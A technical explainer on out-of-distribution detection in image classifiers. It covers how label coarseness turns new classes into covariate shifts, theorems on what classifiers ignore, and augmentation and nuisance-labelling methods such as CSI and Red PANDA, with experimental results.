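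The training pictures and the classifier are the same in both cases. An ordinary classifier is trained on class numbers instead of words, so "dog" and "animal" are both class 1, and its novelty score for the cat doesn't depend on which word the developers had in mind. Detectors built on CLIP are an exception because they compare the picture with the class name, and a picture of a cat probably matches "animal" better than "dog".

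Renaming a class changes which new inputs belong to it but does not change an ordinary classifier. Regrouping the training pictures, for example by merging ten dog breeds into a single class called "dog", changes what the classifier has to learn.

### How coarser labels absorb new classes

Let T be the set of fine labels that occur in training, such as "beagle" and "hatchback", and let g map each fine label to a coarser one. An input whose fine label u is not in T is a semantic shift under the fine labels. If g(u) = g(t) for some t in T, the same input is a covariate shift under the coarse labels, because its coarse label occurred in training.

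Making the labels coarser still, with a second function h, cannot reverse this, because g(u) = g(t) implies h(g(u)) = h(g(t)). Coarsening can therefore turn semantic shifts into covariate shifts, but not the reverse. No class is ever new if the only label is "thing", while every new picture is a semantic shift if each picture has its own label. The table shows some steps in between for a classifier trained on a few breeds of dog and a few models of car.

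| Labels | Dog of an unseen breed | Cat | Sparrow | Woven cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds and car models | Semantic | Semantic | Semantic | Semantic |
| Dog, vehicle | Covariate | Semantic | Semantic | Semantic |
| Mammal, vehicle | Covariate | Covariate | Semantic | Semantic |
| Animal, man-made object | Covariate | Covariate | Covariate | Covariate |

In Wang and colleagues' scheme, each step down the table moves some attributes from the semantic set Y_S to the covariate set Y_C.

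Merging classes can also turn a change in class frequencies into a covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) deliberately creates a covariate shift this way, merging cats and dogs into "animal" and cars and trucks into "vehicle". Suppose 40% of the training pictures show cats and 10% show dogs, and the two shares are reversed in use. P(y) changes if all four classes have their own labels. After merging, half of the pictures are still labelled "animal", and every cat or dog gets that label, so P(y) and P(y|x) stay the same and only P(x) changes.

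A shift that counts as covariate can still cause errors. *BREEDS*, a 2020 benchmark, merges ImageNet classes into broader ones and leaves some subclasses, such as Dalmatians, out of training. On the omitted subclasses, the accuracy of standard models fell by more than 30% in most cases. People who saw example pictures from two groups, without being told what the groups were, sorted pictures of unseen subclasses almost as accurately as pictures of familiar ones. Their task was easier because they chose between two groups, while the models chose among 13 to 30 classes, but their results suggest that people could recognise the broader classes from examples.

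Finding such classes took some manual work. WordNet, the source of ImageNet's labels, groups umbrellas with roofs because both are "coverings", so BREEDS rearranged the hierarchy by appearance.

### The Semantic Difference Space

Long, Zhang and colleagues, who built IS-OOD, also studied how the grouping of the training data affects what a classifier can detect. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024, revised November 2026), they began with a linear classifier and assumed that the inputs of each class i scatter around a centre μ_i, with a variance of 1 in every direction.

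The Semantic Difference Space S is the span of the differences μ_i − μ_j between class centres, which means all sums of multiples of these differences. With k classes, S has at most k − 1 dimensions. The covariate space C contains every direction perpendicular to S. The class centres all have the same coordinates in C, so those coordinates carry no information about the class.

For the dog-and-vehicle classifier, S is therefore a single line. Suppose two features describe each picture, namely how furry the object is and how slit-like its pupils are. In this example, with invented numbers, dogs are centred on (2, 0), vehicles on (−2, 0) and cats on (2, 3). The difference between the two training centres is (4, 0), so S is the furriness axis and C is the pupil axis. Cats differ from dogs by (0, 3), which lies entirely in C. If the developers add a class of vipers centred on (−2, 3), S becomes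 the whole plane and includes the difference between cats and dogs.

Long and colleagues proved that a converged linear classifier ignores C. The classifier computes softmax(Wx), where W contains a weight for each class and each coordinate. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the correct class, plus a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖W‖². After a rotation that separates S from C, the gradient for class i and a coordinate j in C is

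∂Loss/∂W_ij = Cov(p_i, x_j) + λW_ij

where p_i is the probability that the classifier gives to class i. The terms involving the labels cancel, because x_j has the same average in every class. The proof assumes that each class receives the same probability on average, and that the covariance never has the opposite sign to the weight. The second assumption is plausible, since a positive weight makes p_i rise with x_j. Gradient descent then shrinks the weight towards zero. After n steps with learning rate η,

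|W_ij| ≤ (1 − ηλ)^(n/2) × |initial W_ij|

With η and λ both at 0.01, this bound halves about every 14,000 steps.

Once these weights are zero, two groups of inputs whose centres differ only in C produce the same distribution of outputs. In the example, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for cats as for dogs, so no score based on those outputs can separate cats from dogs.

### A four-dimensional example

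Long and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with four classes, centred on (2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, 2), (−2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2). The first centre minus the second is (0, 4, 0, 0), and the first minus the third is (4, 0, 0, 0), so S consists of the first two dimensions and C of the last two. They applied a random rotation to all the data so that S and C didn't line up with the input coordinates, and trained a linear classifier on 1,000 points per class.

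They then compared new points with points from the first class. The table shows how far each group of new points is from the first class in each space, in standard deviations, and the AUROC of maximum softmax probability.

| Centre of the new points | Distance in S | Distance in C | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 51.6% |
| (2, 2, −2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 51.4% |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 0 | 5.7 | 50.5% |
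| (0, 2, 2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 78.4% |
| (0, 2, −2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 78.6% |
| (0, 2, −2, −2) | 2 | 5.7 | 79.5% |

A shift of 5.7 standard deviations in C made no difference, while a shift of 2 in S was fairly easy to detect. Only detectors that depend on the trained classifier miss the shift in C, since a score computed from the data itself using the right direction would reach an AUROC above 99.9%.

A shift in S isn't always detectable either. The point (0, 2) lies midway between two class centres, where the classifier's confidence is low. New points centred on (4, 4) in the first two dimensions would also be shifted in S, but the classifier's confidence would be even higher for them than for the first class. Maximum softmax probability would therefore rank them as more familiar than that class.

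### Do deep networks ignore the same shifts?

Long and colleagues' second theorem doesn't require a linear classifier or Gaussian classes. It limits how strongly a network's output f can respond to a covariate feature c:

|∂f/∂c| ≤ 4ε / (P k p (b − a)²)

The expected training loss is below ε. The lowest probability density of c between the values a and b is p, and P is the probability that a training input falls in the region considered. The constant k relates the loss to the size of the network's errors. The smaller the loss, the less the output can depend on c.

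The bound is informative only where c varies during training. If the developers took all their photographs in the same light, the interval has no width and the bound is infinite, so the theorem does not limit how the network responds to a dog at night. The theorem also assumes that the features are independent and that the slope is constant within the region. Long and colleagues describe it as a conceptual extension of the linear case, because it leaves out much of what happens in real training.

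*Domain Feature Collapse* offers a related argument from information theory about classifiers trained on a single domain, such as X-rays. It models training as a search for a representation z that minimises

I(x; z) − βI(z; y)

so that z contains little information about the image x beyond what helps to predict the label y. If every training image is an X-ray, information about being an X-ray increases the first term and contributes nothing to the second. The ideal z leaves it out, and the classifier can no longer notice that a picture isn't an X-ray. In the paper's 2025 experiments, models trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images.

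Real networks don't always discard this much. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effective number of directions in which a network's features vary for each of eight single-domain datasets. For six of them, it was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, close to the k − 1 dimensions of the linear theory. For photographs of rocks, which vary a lot within each class, it was about 62 times the number of classes.

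They also found the opposite weakness in DINOv2, a network trained on varied images without labels. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it accepted only 1% of images from other domains but 81% of images from new classes within the domain. Training with class labels may make a network insensitive to the domain, but it also trains the network to detect the finer differences that reveal a new class.

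### The same pictures labelled by object and by style

DomainNet's pictures have labels for both object and style, so Long and colleagues could train two networks on the same pictures with different labels, one to recognise 300 kinds of object and the other to recognise five styles. They tested both networks on new objects in the familiar styles, and on familiar objects in a sixth style. They ran the experiment three times, holding out a different style each time. The table gives the AUROC of maximum softmax probability and, in the last column, the object classifier's accuracy on pictures in the held-out style.

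| Held-out style | New objects, trained on objects | New objects, trained on styles | New style, trained on objects | New style, trained on styles | Accuracy on new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw | 75.1% | 51.4% | 80.4% | 94.8% | 14.5% |
| Infograph | 76.3% | 51.7% | 76.2% | 82.4% | 21.9% |
| Clipart | 73.1% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 84.5% | 61.7% |

Training on styles made new objects almost undetectable. In the Quickdraw experiment, all 15 detectors scored between 49.3% and 52.4% on new objects after this training, so switching detectors hardly helped.

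Training on objects did not make new styles undetectable in the same way. The object classifier detected Clipart barely better than chance, but it detected Quickdraw better than new objects. Quickdraw consists of crude line doodles, while Clipart has colours and shading like those of the training pictures. A doodle of a dog has no fur or shading, so a change of style also removes features the network uses to recognise objects.

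Training on labels that match the kind of novelty didn't always help either. When Infograph was the new style, the detector ODIN scored 63.7% after training on objects but only 50.9% after training on styles. With Quickdraw as the new style, a nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 88.0% to 53.9%, and its results after training on styles varied widely between runs.

Long and colleagues attribute the Quickdraw result to a large shift within the network's Semantic Difference Space (S). They explain the easy detection of corrupted and artistic ImageNet pictures in the same way, suggesting that training brought unintended factors into S. For the linear classifier, one can calculate S from the class centres before any test. For deep networks, they infer that a shift lies in S from how well a detector or a trained probe can separate it. This makes the explanation hard to refute, and "semantic"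 then means little more than "affecting the network's features". Even in the linear case, S includes any feature whose average differs between classes, such as a background that is more common in one class.

### Merging and separating dog breeds

Changing how specific the classes are has a similar effect. Long and colleagues trained one network to tell apart 100 of ImageNet's dog breeds. They trained another with those breeds merged into a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. The detectors then had to separate 26 unseen breeds from the familiar ones.

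With the breeds merged, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 51.4%, and no detector exceeded 53.0%. With the breeds separated, maximum softmax probability reached 74.0%. Nine repeated training runs gave almost the same averages, 51.6% and 73.9%. This comparison is less clean than the one on DomainNet because only the first network trained exclusively on dogs, though both trained on the same dog breeds.

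The network trained on separate breeds was also better at detecting new objects that weren't dogs, with an AUROC of 95.2% compared with 81.1%. Long and colleagues suggest that these objects lack the features that distinguish breeds and are therefore easy to recognise as new. The familiar data may also have contributed, since a new object stands out more among dogs alone than among dogs and 99 other classes.

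Finer labels therefore have advantages even for developers who don't care about breeds, but a detector based on them will flag many dogs of unseen breeds, which those developers would regard as false alarms.

### Detecting a shift and generalising over it

The object classifier labelled only 14.5% of Quickdraw pictures correctly, compared with 61.7% of Clipart pictures, although its detection AUROC was highest on Quickdraw and lowest on Clipart. Infograph fell between them on both measures. Long and colleagues conclude that detection and generalisation conflict to some extent, because a shift large enough to detect also disrupts classification. The object classifier's results fit this pattern, though three styles are not much evidence.

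This pattern is desirable for failure detection, because the classifier mislabels about 85% of the doodles and an alarm would usually be justified. The pattern is a problem for developers who want the classifier to recognise the doodles and the detector to accept them.

Training a classifier specifically to detect new classes can make the problem worse. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, studied methods that, like Outlier Exposure, train a classifier to be unsure about new things. They proved a lower bound on its error on covariate-shifted inputs:

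error ≥ A − √2 × (L − log K)^(1/2) − 2d

L measures how uneven the classifier's probabilities are on new classes. Its minimum, log K, occurs when the classifier gives all K known classes the same probability. A is a constant that depends on the data and the available classifiers, and d measures how differently those classifiers can behave on new classes and on covariate-shifted inputs. Training that reduces L raises the minimum possible error. For example, if the classifier responds to a sketch of a dog much as it does to a wolf, training it to give more even probabilities for wolves also makes its probabilities for the sketch more even. The bound is weak when d is large.

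In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, some leading detection methods lost about 15% in accuracy when the pictures contained even slight noise. But the researchers also proposed a method that uses separate measures of uncertainty for the two purposes. It detected new classes at least as well as the methods they compared it with, and it did not lose accuracy on altered pictures. The conflict therefore seems to come largely from using one measure for both purposes.

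### Features that the labels leave out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment to the score can fully solve the problem. Detectors built on a classifier measure whether an input has unusual features or leaves the classifier unsure of its label, but an input from a new class may have ordinary features and still be classified confidently.

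One of their tests nearly reverses the dog-and-vehicle example. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the two animals' features overlapped almost completely. A Mahalanobis detector separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it did real trucks.

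Uncertainty-based detectors can also mistake a familiar picture for a new one. The classifier may be unsure because a photograph shows objects from two known classes and so has more than one correct label. When Li and colleagues used such photographs as the familiar data, these detectors separated them from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

To measure how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both familiar and novel pictures, whereas a normal detector sees no novel ones. Even with a very large version of DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC for separating ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet was more than 5 points short of 100%. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a linear oracle can miss more complicated patterns. In a similar test on the hand-checked NINCO images,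 Long and colleagues raised the AUROC from 93.6% to 96.2% by replacing a linear probe with a small neural network.

The features often contain the necessary information, but a detector has no way of picking out the useful ones. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to both the familiar and the novel pictures. Keeping only the number of components that worked best improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 points on average. The most useful features also differed between novel datasets. With one network, 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The training labels had shaped the features, but choosing which ones to use still required some knowledge of what new things to expect.

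Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested 19 combinations of model and data. In each, a linear classifier with access to novel examples reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The study began with a puzzling AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of documents. The test treated memos as a novel class, but they were not new to the model, which had trained on them, and the detector's reference data included them too. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

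Developers could instead add a class called "anything else" and supply examples. Li and colleagues trained a network this way to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Although "anything else" includes hamsters, the network had learned only from the examples. Li and colleagues also tested Outlier Exposure, which improved detection on most sets of new classes but reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted pictures by more than 10%, as Zhang and colleagues' bound would suggest.

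### When the labels don't match the user's purpose

Labelled examples can sometimes convey which differences matter. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) tests this with generated pictures of objects that vary independently in shape, texture, colour and number. Each attribute divides the same pictures into ten categories. When an algorithm grouped the pictures without labels, using features from the network DINOv2, the groups matched shape with 98.1% accuracy and colour with 11.6%, which is close to chance. Features from another network, MAE, gave 64.7% for colour and 13.5% for shape. No single grouping could have matched all four attributes.

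Vaze and colleagues then gave a learning method labels for five of the ten categories of one attribute and used it to sort the remaining pictures, including those from the other five categories. Starting from an untrained network, the method scored 97.8% for shape and 96.7% for colour, so the labels had largely established which attribute to use. It scored lower for number (67.6%) and texture (58.1%). Starting from DINOv2 instead raised the texture score to 76.5% but lowered the number score to 51.3%, so the choice of network still mattered after the labels had specified the task.

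These pictures were unusually informative because every colour appeared with every shape, so labels based on shape gave plenty of evidence that colour was irrelevant. The dog-and-vehicle pictures don't show whether the dogs' label also covers cats. All the animals in them are dogs, so even a million more such pictures would fit "dog" and "animal" equally well.

Developers can resolve this ambiguity by defining each label, but the labels may still not match what a user wants to find. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half of the pictures show dogs and the breeds within each species are equally common, each dog breed has a probability of 0.0005 and each cat breed 0.05. A detector based on the probability of each breed would rate every dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat. That rating is useless to someone looking for other species, who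 needs only the categories "dog" and "cat", but someone looking for rare breeds needs the finer categories. Li and colleagues conclude that the definition of out-of-distribution is "ultimately user-defined".

One definition in the survey by Yang and colleagues describes OOD inputs as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Developers can estimate where a model cannot generalize by testing its accuracy. "Does not want" has to refer to the purposes of the people who build or use the model, since a model has no wishes about its own use.

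Class names therefore settle what counts as new only relative to those names, as the weak version of the thesis implies. The strong version would require the names to express someone's considered priorities, but they may not, because developers often inherit them with a dataset. For example, ImageNet-1K has 126 classes of dog, so a detector trained on its labels will tend to flag an unfamiliar breed as new, even if its users only want to know when a picture shows something other than a dog.

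## How do designers tell a detector what to ignore?

Developers who use existing class names can still make a detector accept a picture of a dog at night. They usually do this with augmentation, but they can also label the nuisance variable in each picture or describe it in words.

### Augmentation as an instruction

If developers darken a photograph of a dog and keep the label "dog", they tell the classifier that brightness doesn't affect the label. Contrastive learning allows a similar instruction without class labels. It trains a network to give altered copies of the same picture similar features, and to give different pictures dissimilar ones. For each picture, training reduces

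loss = −log (sum over matching copies of exp(sim/τ) / sum over all other pictures of exp(sim/τ))

Here sim is the similarity between two pictures' features, from −1 to 1, and τ is a constant. The second sum includes the matching copies.

Suppose τ is 0.5, and a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.9 to a recoloured copy, 0.8 to a copy rotated by 90 degrees and 0.1 to a photograph of another dog. Dividing each similarity by τ and taking the exponential gives about 6.0, 5.0 and 1.2. If the developers treat rotation as a nuisance, they count both copies as matches. The matches then make up 11.0/12.2, or 90%, of the total, so the loss is already small. If they treat rotation as a sign of novelty, they count the rotated copy as a different picture. The share then falls to about 50%, and training will push the rotated copy away from the original.

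Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) tried both treatments on one-class CIFAR-10 in *CSI*. This test treats one of the ten classes as familiar and the other nine as novel, then averages the results over all ten choices of familiar class. Their baseline network, which already treated cropping, flipping and colour changes as nuisances, had an AUROC of 87.9%. The table shows the AUROC after they added one more alteration.

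| Added alteration | Treated as a nuisance | Treated as a sign of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffling parts of the picture | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Noise | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Blur | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Blanking out a patch | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Edge filter | 85.0% | 88.3% |

The novel pictures in this test were ordinary photographs of other classes, not rotated ones, so rotation helped indirectly. This is likely because detecting a rotated horse requires the network to learn what an upright one looks like, which also helps it tell a horse from a ship. Pushing rotated copies away accounts for only part of the gain. CSI also trains the network to identify which rotation was applied to a picture, and uses the result in the novelty score. Pushing copies away without this task gave 91.6%, and the task alone gave 88.6%.

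Treating a change as a nuisance can be just as useful. When Tack and colleagues removed cropping from the baseline's list of nuisances, its AUROC fell from 87.9% to 55.7%. Removing random colour changes instead lowered it to 78.8%.

Developers could not have found the best way to treat rotation by checking how well the features separate known classes. In such a test on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a simple classifier was 90.5% accurate with the baseline features and 90.2% with CSI's.

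The best alteration also depends on the data. Tack and colleagues used the Describable Textures dataset as familiar data and pictures of textiles as novel data. A rotated texture usually still looks like an ordinary texture, and CSI did worse than the baseline when it treated rotation as the sign of novelty. It did better than the baseline when it used noise instead.

To choose an alteration, they measured how well the baseline network could distinguish altered training pictures from the originals. On CIFAR-10, rotation was the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 85.2%, and it was also the most useful sign of novelty. This procedure needs no examples of novel classes, but people still chose the candidate alterations and had already trained the baseline network to ignore changes in cropping and colour. The procedure also measures only whether an alteration makes a picture unusual, not whether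 users want an alarm for it. If users often hold their phones sideways, a rotated picture of a dog should not trigger an alarm, even if such pictures are unusual in the training data.

### What does "content" mean in the content-style theorem?

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved that contrastive training can separate two parts of a picture. The title may suggest that the method discovers which part matters, but the definitions leave that to the person who chooses the augmentations.

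They model a picture as x = f(c, s), where c is its content and s its style. Augmentation produces a second picture, x̃ = f(c, s̃), with the same content and a changed style. An encoder g, the network that turns pictures into features, minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the average squared difference between the features of the two pictures. H is entropy, which measures how widely the features spread. It stops the encoder from giving every picture the same features. According to the theorem, g(x) contains all the information about c and none about s at the minimum.

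A feature that depends on style would differ between the two pictures and increase the first term. Leaving out some of the content would reduce the spread of the features and so increase the loss through the second term.

The proof assumes that f is smooth and invertible, that nearly all combinations of content and style can occur, that every style variable sometimes changes, and that the encoder has the right number of outputs. It also assumes unlimited data and perfect training, but it doesn't require content and style to be independent. It is consistent with Locatello and colleagues' proof that underlying factors cannot be separated using unlabelled data alone, because the pairs of pictures supply additional information.

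Content in this theorem means whatever the augmentations never change. If a dataset contains shapes of various colours and developers augment it by recolouring them, colour is style and shape is content, so a detector using the resulting features can detect a new shape but not a new colour. If they change the shapes and keep the colours, the reverse is true. The theorem covers both cases, and von Kügelgen and colleagues state that the choice of augmentation "implicitly defines content and style". The theorem fits the weak version of the thesis because it explains how training carries out a choice that somebody has already made.

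Training may also fail to implement the designer's choice of what to ignore. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered pictures of seven objects, including a teapot, a cow and a dragon, and measured what information remained in the features after training with different augmentations. They scored each property, with 1 meaning that the features fully reveal it.

| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Background colour |
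|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour changes | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour changes | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Rotation of the picture | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.99 |

Cropping a picture doesn't change the class of the object in it, so the class should count as content. But after the network was trained with small crops alone, its features predicted the class no better than random guessing among seven objects. The background colour was enough to match two crops of the same picture, and the network apparently relied on it. A detector built on these features might react to a new background and miss a new object.

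Editing pixels is an imprecise way to specify a nuisance. Rotating the whole picture, for example, also moved the object, so the features lost information about its position. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the colours in the three-dimensional scene and rendered it again, the score for object class was 1.00, compared with 0.42 when they changed the colours of the finished picture.

### Does the alteration match the real anomalies?

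Developers who use altered pictures as examples of novelty are substituting them for real novel inputs that they don't have. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, studied how good a substitute these pictures have to be. They tested three kinds of detector on 420 tasks. In 360 tasks, one class was normal and another was anomalous. In the other 60, they created the anomalies themselves by blanking out a patch, flipping the picture or inverting its colours, so they knew exactly how the anomalies differed from normal pictures.

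One detector was a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore the original picture from an altered copy. The more its output differs from its input, the higher the novelty score. The table shows this detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Alteration in training | Anomalies with a blank patch | Flipped anomalies | Anomalies with inverted colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank patch | 97.4% | 59.3% | 65.4% |
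| Flip | 77.1% | 86.5% | 77.2% |
| Inverted colours | 74.6% | 66.3% | 97.0% |

Each alteration worked best on anomalies of its own kind, and the same was true of the other two detectors. A test with 6 as the familiar digit and 9 as the anomaly shows why. A network trained to restore rotated sixes tends to turn a 9 into a 6, so its output differs greatly from its input. Its AUROC was 90.3%, compared with 54.9% for an autoencoder trained without alterations.

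Even the right type of alteration can be worse than none if it poorly matches the anomalies. In the tests with blank patches, the patches in the anomalies averaged 19% of the picture's width. Training with patches of a similar size helped, but with patches of 60% or more, the detector did worse than one trained without augmentation.

No single alteration matches the difference between two natural classes. Geometric changes such as rotation and flipping generally worked best on the 360 tasks with real classes, but a better average can hide losses on particular classes. With airplanes as the familiar class, training on rotated airplanes made one detector better at flagging birds, frogs and deer, but worse at flagging cars and trucks, which were easy to detect without augmentation. The developers had in effect favored some kinds of novelty at the expense of others, probably without meaning to.

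Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of matching augmentations to anomalies may seem obvious. But developers usually don't know what the anomalies will be, and the researchers criticise earlier studies for choosing different augmentations for different datasets without justification. CSI's result of 94.3% is therefore evidence that rotation suits the CIFAR-10 classes, not that the method can detect novelty in general.

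*End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2025) describes a successor that chooses the strength of the alteration automatically. The method uses a second, unlabelled set of pictures that contains both normal and anomalous examples. It adjusts settings such as the angle of rotation until the normal training pictures and their altered copies together resemble this second set. It outperformed detectors with manually chosen settings across 41 tasks.

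This nearly lets unlabelled data define novelty, but the method assumes that the normal pictures in both sets come from the same distribution. If the second set also contained normal parts under new lighting, the method could adjust the augmentation to imitate that lighting. Someone therefore has to ensure that the second set differs from the first only in ways that should trigger an alarm.

### Labelling the nuisance with Red PANDA

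Simple augmentations can darken a photograph of a bus but cannot replace the driver. In *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022), the operator therefore labels the nuisance in each training picture. In the paper's example, a detector trained on videos of normal traffic has to find traffic violations. All the taxi drivers in the training videos are women and all the bus drivers are men, so a typical detector is likely to flag a woman driving a bus, even if she is driving lawfully. If the operator declares gender a nuisance, the detector should ignore it and respond only to the driving.

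Red PANDA starts with normal training pictures, each labelled with its value for the nuisance variable. The labels may come from existing records, such as those showing which camera took each picture, or from another model. For example, CLIP was 99.97% accurate at labelling pictures of shoes as photographs or sketches.

The method divides the pictures into groups by nuisance value and applies contrastive training within each group. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet, it reduces

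L_con = log (sum over pairs in the same group of exp(sim))

This pushes apart pictures within the same group, but not pictures from different groups. For example, it would separate pictures of women from each other and pictures of men from each other. A feature that records only gender has the same value throughout a group, so it does not help separate the group's members. As each group spreads out over the available space, the groups tend to overlap, and the features reveal less about the nuisance.

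Training could still discard useful information along with the nuisance. To prevent this, a second network, the generator, reconstructs each picture from its features and its nuisance label. The label supplies the nuisance, so the features need to supply everything else. Another term in the loss keeps the features stable when the picture is slightly blurred or its contrast or saturation changes.

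Once training is complete, Red PANDA applies a nearest-neighbour detector to the learned features. New pictures do not need a nuisance label.

To test the method, Cohen and colleagues left certain combinations of attributes out of the training data. For example, they removed pictures of one car model taken from a particular angle, but kept pictures of that model from other angles and of other models from that angle. They called the missing combinations pseudo-anomalies, because a detector should accept them. The table compares Red PANDA with DN2, which applies nearest-neighbour scoring to the features of an ImageNet network without removing the nuisance. In the third column, the ideal AUROC is 50%, because pseudo-anomalies should look no more novel than familiar pictures.

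| Dataset and nuisance | True anomalies against all normal pictures | Pseudo-anomalies against familiar pictures | True anomalies against pseudo-anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, camera angle | DN2 94.6%, Red PANDA 98.5% | DN2 56.4%, Red PANDA 50.6% | DN2 91.6%, Red PANDA 98.0% |
| Toy figures and vehicles, camera angle | DN2 90.8%, Red PANDA 95.3% | DN2 81.9%, Red PANDA 58.1% | DN2 76.8%, Red PANDA 94.3% |
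| Shoes, photograph or sketch | DN2 50.0%, Red PANDA 78.1% | DN2 63.1%, Red PANDA 71.1% | DN2 45.5%, Red PANDA 71.9% |

Red PANDA's largest gain in accepting pseudo-anomalies was on the toys. On the shoes, it ranked pseudo-anomalies above familiar pictures more often than DN2 did, but DN2 detected the true anomalies, slippers, no better than chance. All three datasets are synthetic or carefully curated, and Cohen and colleagues warn that methods of this kind do less well on ordinary images.

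The method assumes that the nuisance never affects whether an input is anomalous. This may be false even for an attribute that usually doesn't matter. Suppose an operator looking for unusual vehicles labels the direction a car faces as a nuisance. The detector may then accept a car facing the wrong way on a one-way street, because training removed the evidence of the violation.

Cohen and colleagues also require the groups to be fairly similar in their other attributes. Taken literally, the bus example violates this condition, because every picture of a woman shows a taxi and every picture of a man shows a bus. Making the two groups overlap could therefore remove the difference between taxis and buses as well as the difference between women and men. The training data would need at least some women driving buses or men driving taxis to separate differences between drivers from differences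 between vehicles.

Labelling nuisances spares operators from having to predict what an anomaly will look like. They may not be able to list every kind of bad driving, but they can know in advance that gender is irrelevant. In the published version of *Red PANDA*, Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2023) note that operators may disagree about which attributes are meaningful, for example about whether pose is. The 2022 version mentions both legal or moral reasons and technical knowledge as grounds for excluding an attribute. Legal or moral reasons fit the strong version of the thesis, while technical knowledge may be purely factual.

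### When a familiar nuisance hides something new

Red PANDA is meant to prevent false alarms about unusual nuisance values, but a familiar nuisance value can also cause a detector to miss something new. The classes in the Waterbirds dataset are waterbirds and landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. A detector may miss a boat on a lake, which is neither kind of bird, because the background is familiar. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call such pictures shared-nuisance OOD inputs. They expect these inputs to be common, since a factory's defective products, for example, appear on the same floor as its good ones.

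Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that detection becomes much worse as the correlation between nuisance and label in the training data gets stronger. Zhang and Ranganath's explanation is that the classifier learns to rely on the nuisance. If 90% of waterbirds appear over water and 90% of landbirds over land, a classifier can be 90% accurate using only the background. It will then confidently label a boat on water a waterbird, and a detector based on its confidence will accept the boat.

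Their remedy is to train the classifier as if background and label were independent, using a method from Puli and colleagues. Each training picture with label y and nuisance value z receives the weight

weight = p(y) / p(y|z)

Suppose there are pictures of 50 waterbirds, 45 of them over water, and 50 landbirds, 45 of them over land. Each picture's weight is its bird type's share of all the pictures divided by that type's share of the pictures with the same background. Waterbirds make up half of all the pictures and 90% of those over water, so a waterbird over water has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A landbird over water has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 45 waterbirds over water then have a total weight of 25, as do the five landbirds over water. The two types also have equal total weight over land, so the background no longer helps to predict the type of bird.

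Detectors that compare features, such as Mahalanobis detectors, have another problem. Even if the classifier doesn't rely on the background, its features may still record it, which makes the boat look more like the familiar birds. For these detectors, Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty to the reweighted classification loss:

loss = classification loss + λ I(z; r(x), y)

In this formula, r(x) is the picture's features, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and I is the mutual information between the nuisance and the features and label taken together. The penalty is zero only if the features carry no information about the nuisance, even when the label is known.

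The penalty needs to include the label. Suppose a feature is 1 for waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, and 0 for the other two combinations. In the reweighted data, this feature alone does not predict the background, but together with the label (the kind of bird) it determines the background exactly.

The reweighting is needed too, because background and bird are correlated in the original data. Without it, removing all information about the background from the features would also remove much of the information about the bird.

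In Waterbirds, with a correlation strength of 0.7, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC on shared-nuisance pictures from 82.1% to 86.9%. Ming, Yin and Li had tried five existing methods for making classifiers work in new settings, which scored between 81.1% and 82.9%, compared with 81.0% for ordinary training. The penalty generally helped feature-based detectors, but less consistently on coloured digits, and on photographs of celebrities when the correlation was strong. The features still contained some information about the nuisance after training.

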